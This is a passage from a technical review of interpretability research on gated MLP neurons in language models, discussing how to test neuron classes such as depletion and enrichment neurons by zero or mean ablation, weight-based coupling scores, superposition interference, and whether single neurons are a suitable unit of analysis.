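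An obvious next step would be to compute the cosines between channels instead of whole vectors. These cosines would need careful interpretation, because ROTATE's loss keeps every channel close to the original vector. The channels of one vector are therefore not independent (their average absolute cosine was about 0.22 in the best configuration), and a cosine between channels of two vectors would partly reflect the cosine between the vectors. ROTATE also finds only channels that can be described with vocabulary tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues note that it can't describe entropy neurons, which write in directions that almost no token uses.

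## Testing the classes by ablation, and what weights leave out

A neuron's class describes how it would change the residual stream, but not whether the model's predictions depend on that change. Ablating the neurons of a class and measuring how much worse the model becomes can show whether they do. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) left such experiments for future work, so their study contains no causal evidence for the roles they propose for conditional enrichment and depletion neurons.

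### A fair comparison set

Removing any large set of neurons makes a model worse, so the damage means something only next to the damage from a comparison set. The usual choice is random neurons, equally many and from the same layers. The layer matters because depletion neurons mostly sit near the end of the model, where a neuron affects the output more directly. The number matters because the classes differ enormously in size. OLMo-7B has 847 depletion neurons and 122,347 conditional enrichment neurons, more than a third of the model. Ablating all of the latter would probably ruin the model whatever they do. Equal samples from each class avoid this:

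```
n = 50
for each layer:
    for each class with at least n neurons in the layer:
        repeat 100 times:
            A = n random neurons of the class
            B = n random neurons of the layer outside the class
            save loss(model without A) - loss(model without B)
```

If a class has fewer than 50 neurons in a layer, the test has to ablate the whole class and compare the damage with that from ablating many random sets of neurons. If r out of K random sets do at least as much damage as the class, the p-value is (r + 1)/(K + 1). The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/6 with five random sets and 0.01 with 99, however large the gap in damage.

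Comparing depletion neurons with the same number of other neurons from the same layers is enough to show that they matter more, but not that they matter because they deplete. They might write longer vectors or activate more often, and about half of OLMo-7B's typical depletion neurons also count as prediction or partition neurons. Showing that depletion is the reason would require comparison neurons that write equally large vectors about equally often and have the same output roles. Kong and colleagues used a stricter, perplexity-matched control, which compares two interventions that do the same overall damage.

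Average loss can also hide effects that are limited to certain tasks or positions. If conditional enrichment neurons add facts about a subject, ablating them should hurt factual recall more than grammar, and mostly at the positions where the subject's name ends. A neuron that is easy to describe may also not be important. When Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) deleted neurons from trained networks, the highly selective ones were no more important than the others.

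### Zero or mean ablation

Ablating a neuron in a gated MLP means replacing its activation, the product of the gate's output and the input value, before it goes into the down projection. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* sets this activation to zero. Mean ablation requires averaging the product itself. If the gate's output and the input value are 2 and 3 on one token and 0 and −1 on another, the mean activation is 3, but the product of the two means is only 1. As when recording activations, it makes sense to leave out the first token of each text.

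Zero ablation removes everything the neuron writes, whereas mean ablation keeps the constant part and removes only the variation. The difference matters for neurons that weaken a direction. Take the earlier example of a GELU neuron that reads a component of 1, 2 or 3 and writes −0.5 times its activation, which is about 2, 3 or 4:

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron intact | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
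| Zero ablation | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Mean ablation | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The intact neuron shifts the values down and halves their spread. Mean ablation undoes only the halving, while zero ablation undoes both. Comparing the two shows whether later layers depend on the shift, which is the same on every token, or on the reduced spread.

The choice of ablation method can reverse a conclusion. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B on questions about capital cities with two possible answers. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the model's margin for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. But replacing the 12 activations with their average over other capital questions, or with their values from another such question, changed the margin by 1% at most. The neurons evidently supply something common to all these questions rather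 than information about a particular capital. Zero ablation alone would probably have suggested that they store the answers.

Ahmad and colleagues treat every replacement value as a "dose". They compare a neuron's activation on a true statement with its activation on a false version of the same statement. With m as the midpoint of the two activations, Δ as the other statement's activation minus this one's, and v as the replacement value,

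dose = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the other statement's value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on the true statement and 6 on the false one. Mean ablation sets both activations to 8, which is a dose of 0 for each. Zero ablation is a dose of −4 for the true statement and 4 for the false one, so it pushes both activations further towards "false" than the false statement's own value of 6. Zero is a neutral value only for neurons whose activations are usually close to it.

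Ablation can also understate a neuron's importance, because later components change their behaviour when the neuron's signal disappears. Of the 81 later units Ahmad and colleagues tested, 52 opposed the main neurons' signal and 16 reinforced it. The 52 oppose the signal even in the intact model, so their opposition weakens when the signal does, which looks like a repair of the damage. A small rise in loss is therefore weak evidence that a class does nothing.

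### Testing the geometry instead of the neuron

Ablating a depletion neuron also removes the part of its output that is at right angles to its input vector. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) raises a related problem, which is that zeroing a neuron removes its contribution to every feature it takes part in. The method in that paper changes the output vector and leaves the activation as it is for a given input. The same idea would allow a sharper test of the classes. With ŵ_in as the input vector scaled to length 1, one can remove only the part of the output that makes the neuron a depletion neuron:

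w_out′ = w_out − (w_out · ŵ_in) ŵ_in

If the input–output cosine is −0.6, this removes 36% of the squared length and leaves a vector 0.8 times as long. As a control, one can keep the part along the input vector and shrink the rest from 0.8 to 0.53 of the original length, which also gives a total of 0.8. If the first edit hurts the model more than the second, the model depends on the depletion itself. (The control works only up to an absolute cosine of 0.71, beyond which the rest is too short to shrink by enough.)

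No one appears to have run this test on gated neurons, but Oh and colleagues ran a similar one on GELU models they trained. They flipped the output vectors of neurons that write against their reading vector, which turns weakening into strengthening but preserves all lengths and reading vectors. This shifted the model's predictions towards common tokens. In another experiment, they reassigned output vectors to different neurons partway through training, then continued training. The output vectors changed to fit their new reading vectors, while the reading vectors stayed much the same. So in ungated models, at least, training seems to maintain the relation between what a neuron reads and what it writes, rather than producing it as a by-product of learning the two separately.

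### The follow-up on weakening neurons

Gerstner and Schütze wrote a follow-up with two co-authors, *Weakening neurons*, and attribute an "outsize influence" to these neurons in its subtitle. According to Oh and colleagues, the follow-up uses the same input–output cosine to sort gated neurons into strengthening and weakening ones, and compares them with mismatched pairs of vectors, a baseline that the 2025 paper lacked.

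As Dam and Gopalakrishnan use it, "weakening" is a broader term than "depletion". It covers depletion and conditional depletion neurons, as well as every neuron whose output vector is only slightly opposed to its input vector. A result about weakening neurons applies to the depletion classes only if it also holds for neurons whose two vectors are strongly opposed.

### How well weights predict effects

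Other studies have chosen components by their weights and then ablated them. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scored every pair of components in GPT-2 and six other models by how well the directions that one writes match the directions that the other reads. If W is the matrix with which one component writes and R the matrix with which the other reads, the score is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

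where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two neurons, W and R are single vectors and C is the absolute value of their cosine. For random directions, the average of C² is 1/d, as it is for the squared cosine of two vectors.

Wang then mean-ablated the GPT-2 neurons most strongly coupled to induction heads and, for comparison, five random sets matched in size and layer. Ablating the top 1,000 neurons removed 19.5% of the induction gain (the improvement in prediction when a passage repeats), compared with 0.1% for the random sets. Ablating the top 100 removed less than 1%.

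The top 1,000 neurons are under 3% of GPT-2 Small's 36,864, and the weights clearly identify a group that matters. They are much worse at ranking the neurons within it. If all 1,000 contributed equally, the top 100 would account for about 2%, but they account for less than half of that. Redundancy may explain part of the shortfall, because the other 900 can compensate when the top 100 are ablated. Weights did better with attention heads. Ablating one community of heads that Wang identified from the weights eliminated 94.7% of the model's copying from context.

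The weight score of Ahmad and colleagues has a similar limit. It predicts the size of a later unit's response but not whether the unit opposes or reinforces the disturbed neuron. For gated neurons, the free choice of sign is enough to explain this limit, because it makes the sign of a cosine between two different neurons arbitrary. Finding the real sign requires following the effect through the later neuron's gate and output vector to the prediction.

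Classifying neurons from their weights works better when another method has already found the direction to look for. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found a subspace of the residual stream that carries the result of an addition in Llama, then looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output vectors lie largely in it. These made up 0.2% of the layer's neurons. With all the layer's other neurons ablated, the model got 86% of additions right, compared with 95% with no ablation.

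### What a cosine leaves out

Oh and colleagues rank neurons by the dot product of the output vector with an averaged reading vector, because a cosine ignores how long the two vectors are. Suppose the product of the two lengths is 0.2 for one neuron and 2 for another, and their cosines are −0.9 and −0.3. Their dot products are then −0.18 and −0.6. The second neuron weakens its own input direction more than three times as strongly per unit of input, but its cosine is too weak to meet the 0.5 cutoff for the depletion classes. At the extreme, zeroing a single very large weight in a down projection can stop some models from producing coherent text.

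The weights don't show how often a neuron's inputs occur. A neuron that lowers the loss by 2 on one token in 10,000 improves the average by only 0.0002, which a test on a small sample of text would miss. Measuring the neuron's effect on the loss on the tokens where it is most active shows whether it is useless or specialised.

**Which later components read the output.** Depleting or enriching a direction has no effect if no later component reads it, and otherwise the effect depends on how later components use it. In the GELU models that Oh and colleagues studied, most neurons act through the reading vectors of later layers, and few affect the token scores directly. These readers are hard to identify one by one. Wang found an absolute cosine of at least 0.5 in only 2,066 of the 623 million pairs of an earlier and a later neuron in GPT-2 Small. A neuron's output therefore usually reaches many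 later neurons weakly rather than one strongly.

**Cooperation between neurons.** The six classes compare vectors within one neuron, but a behaviour often depends on several neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examined six neurons behind a pattern it calls "an + vowel". It ablated all other neurons in the six layers, except a few that are always on, and then tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts. The table gives the KL divergence, which measures how far the predictions move from those of the intact model.

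| Neurons kept | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| none of the six | 4.56 |
| 14.11888 only | 0.68 |
| 14.11888 and 5.3846 | 0.07 |
| all six | 0.06 |

Neuron 14.11888 alone produces most of the group's effect, but other members can largely replace it, so ablating neurons one at a time would make such a group look unimportant. The 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B behaved differently, since the effect of ablating several together was almost exactly the sum of the single effects. The cosines would not distinguish these two cases.

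### Interference from superposition

The directions of unrelated concepts overlap in the residual stream, which is called superposition. A weight can therefore connect two components that have nothing to do with each other. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 study from Anthropic, looked for such connections in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters.

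The study replaced the MLP neurons with 4,096 features from a transcoder, a network that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output with units that are easier to interpret. It then computed the direct connections among tokens, positions, features and output scores, about 331 million "virtual weights". The effectiveness of a virtual weight is how much the model's predictions change without it. Its helpfulness is how much the loss rises without it, so a negative value means the weight is harmful. Interference weights are ineffective or harmful.

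The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to the output promotes "utions", as if the two formed a word. "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. It does little harm because other paths outweigh it, and its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the token's most effective weights.

A vocabulary projection ranks tokens by the same kind of weight, so some of its top tokens may be like "utions": the neuron promotes them, but only in contexts where they could not be the next word. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were also helpful ones. But the study found helpful and harmful weights at every size, so size alone can't separate them. Effectiveness separates them better. Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by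 less than 0.1. But measuring effectiveness took about 537 million tokens of text, so it loses the main advantage of a method that needs only the model file.

Large weights can also cancel each other. One feature that activates on line breaks has its largest positive incoming weights from token positions, but position also reaches it through attention, and the two contributions add up to a roughly constant value. Someone reading only the first set of weights would wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position.

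The cosines within a neuron have a similar problem. An input–output cosine of 0.2 could reflect a function or an overlap that training had no reason to remove. The baseline of mismatched pairs helps to tell the two apart, but a large cosine could still have no effect because the neuron rarely activates. It is also unknown how much interference there is in a model like Llama, since the Anthropic model has a single layer, no normalisation and features in place of neurons.

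### Is a neuron the right unit?

If concepts are spread over many neurons, a single neuron's class may describe an arbitrary slice of several computations. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, offer the most direct reply. They looked for the smallest set of neurons that lets Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents". Their measure m is the score of the right form minus that of the wrong one. They estimated each neuron's influence on m, kept those with the most, and mean-ablated all the others:

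faithfulness = (m with only the set intact − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1. It also has a completeness of 0, which is measured by ablating the set and leaving the rest intact. A set of about 200 neurons came close to both values, counting a neuron at two token positions as two. The model has 458,752 neurons. Getting similar results took about as many sparse autoencoder features, which many researchers prefer because neurons seemed to mix too many concepts.

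Earlier comparisons had favoured the autoencoders partly because they measured neurons using the MLP layer's output vector, whose coordinates have no special meaning, instead of the activations before the down projection. Switching to the activations made the sets about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating influence closed the rest of the gap.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also found that many learned features are close copies of single neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, seven of eight features that track a character's position within a line matched a single neuron's response. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the contributions of the features that correspond to the addition neurons in layer 18 lowered addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

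The strongest claims come from the company Goodfire. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the neurons in an early image model were confusing because of problems with its architecture and weak interpretability tools, not because of superposition. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe neurons in language models as sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. In a mixture-of-experts model, they kept only the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts on each token, and the loss rose by 2.9%.

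inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this test on 23 models with the same limit on the loss. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% within the Gemma 3 family, but the number they need per token rises about twentyfold. That is still a lot of neurons to explain for one prediction. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which reads and edits transformers through their weights, calls the adequacy of raw neurons unsettled.

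Arora and colleagues show that small sets of neurons can control a behaviour, which makes it worthwhile to describe neurons one at a time. But they chose their neurons by influence on a task, not by cosines, so their result doesn't show that the six classes are the right description.

Work on neurons as units also suggests a finer division than the classes allow. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, neuron 28.2760 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It does so only through negative activations, the only ones that occur while its gate is open. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles",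 and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function. The six classes give both poles the same label, but a conditional enrichment neuron strengthens its input direction at one pole and the opposite direction at the other, and these may represent unrelated things.
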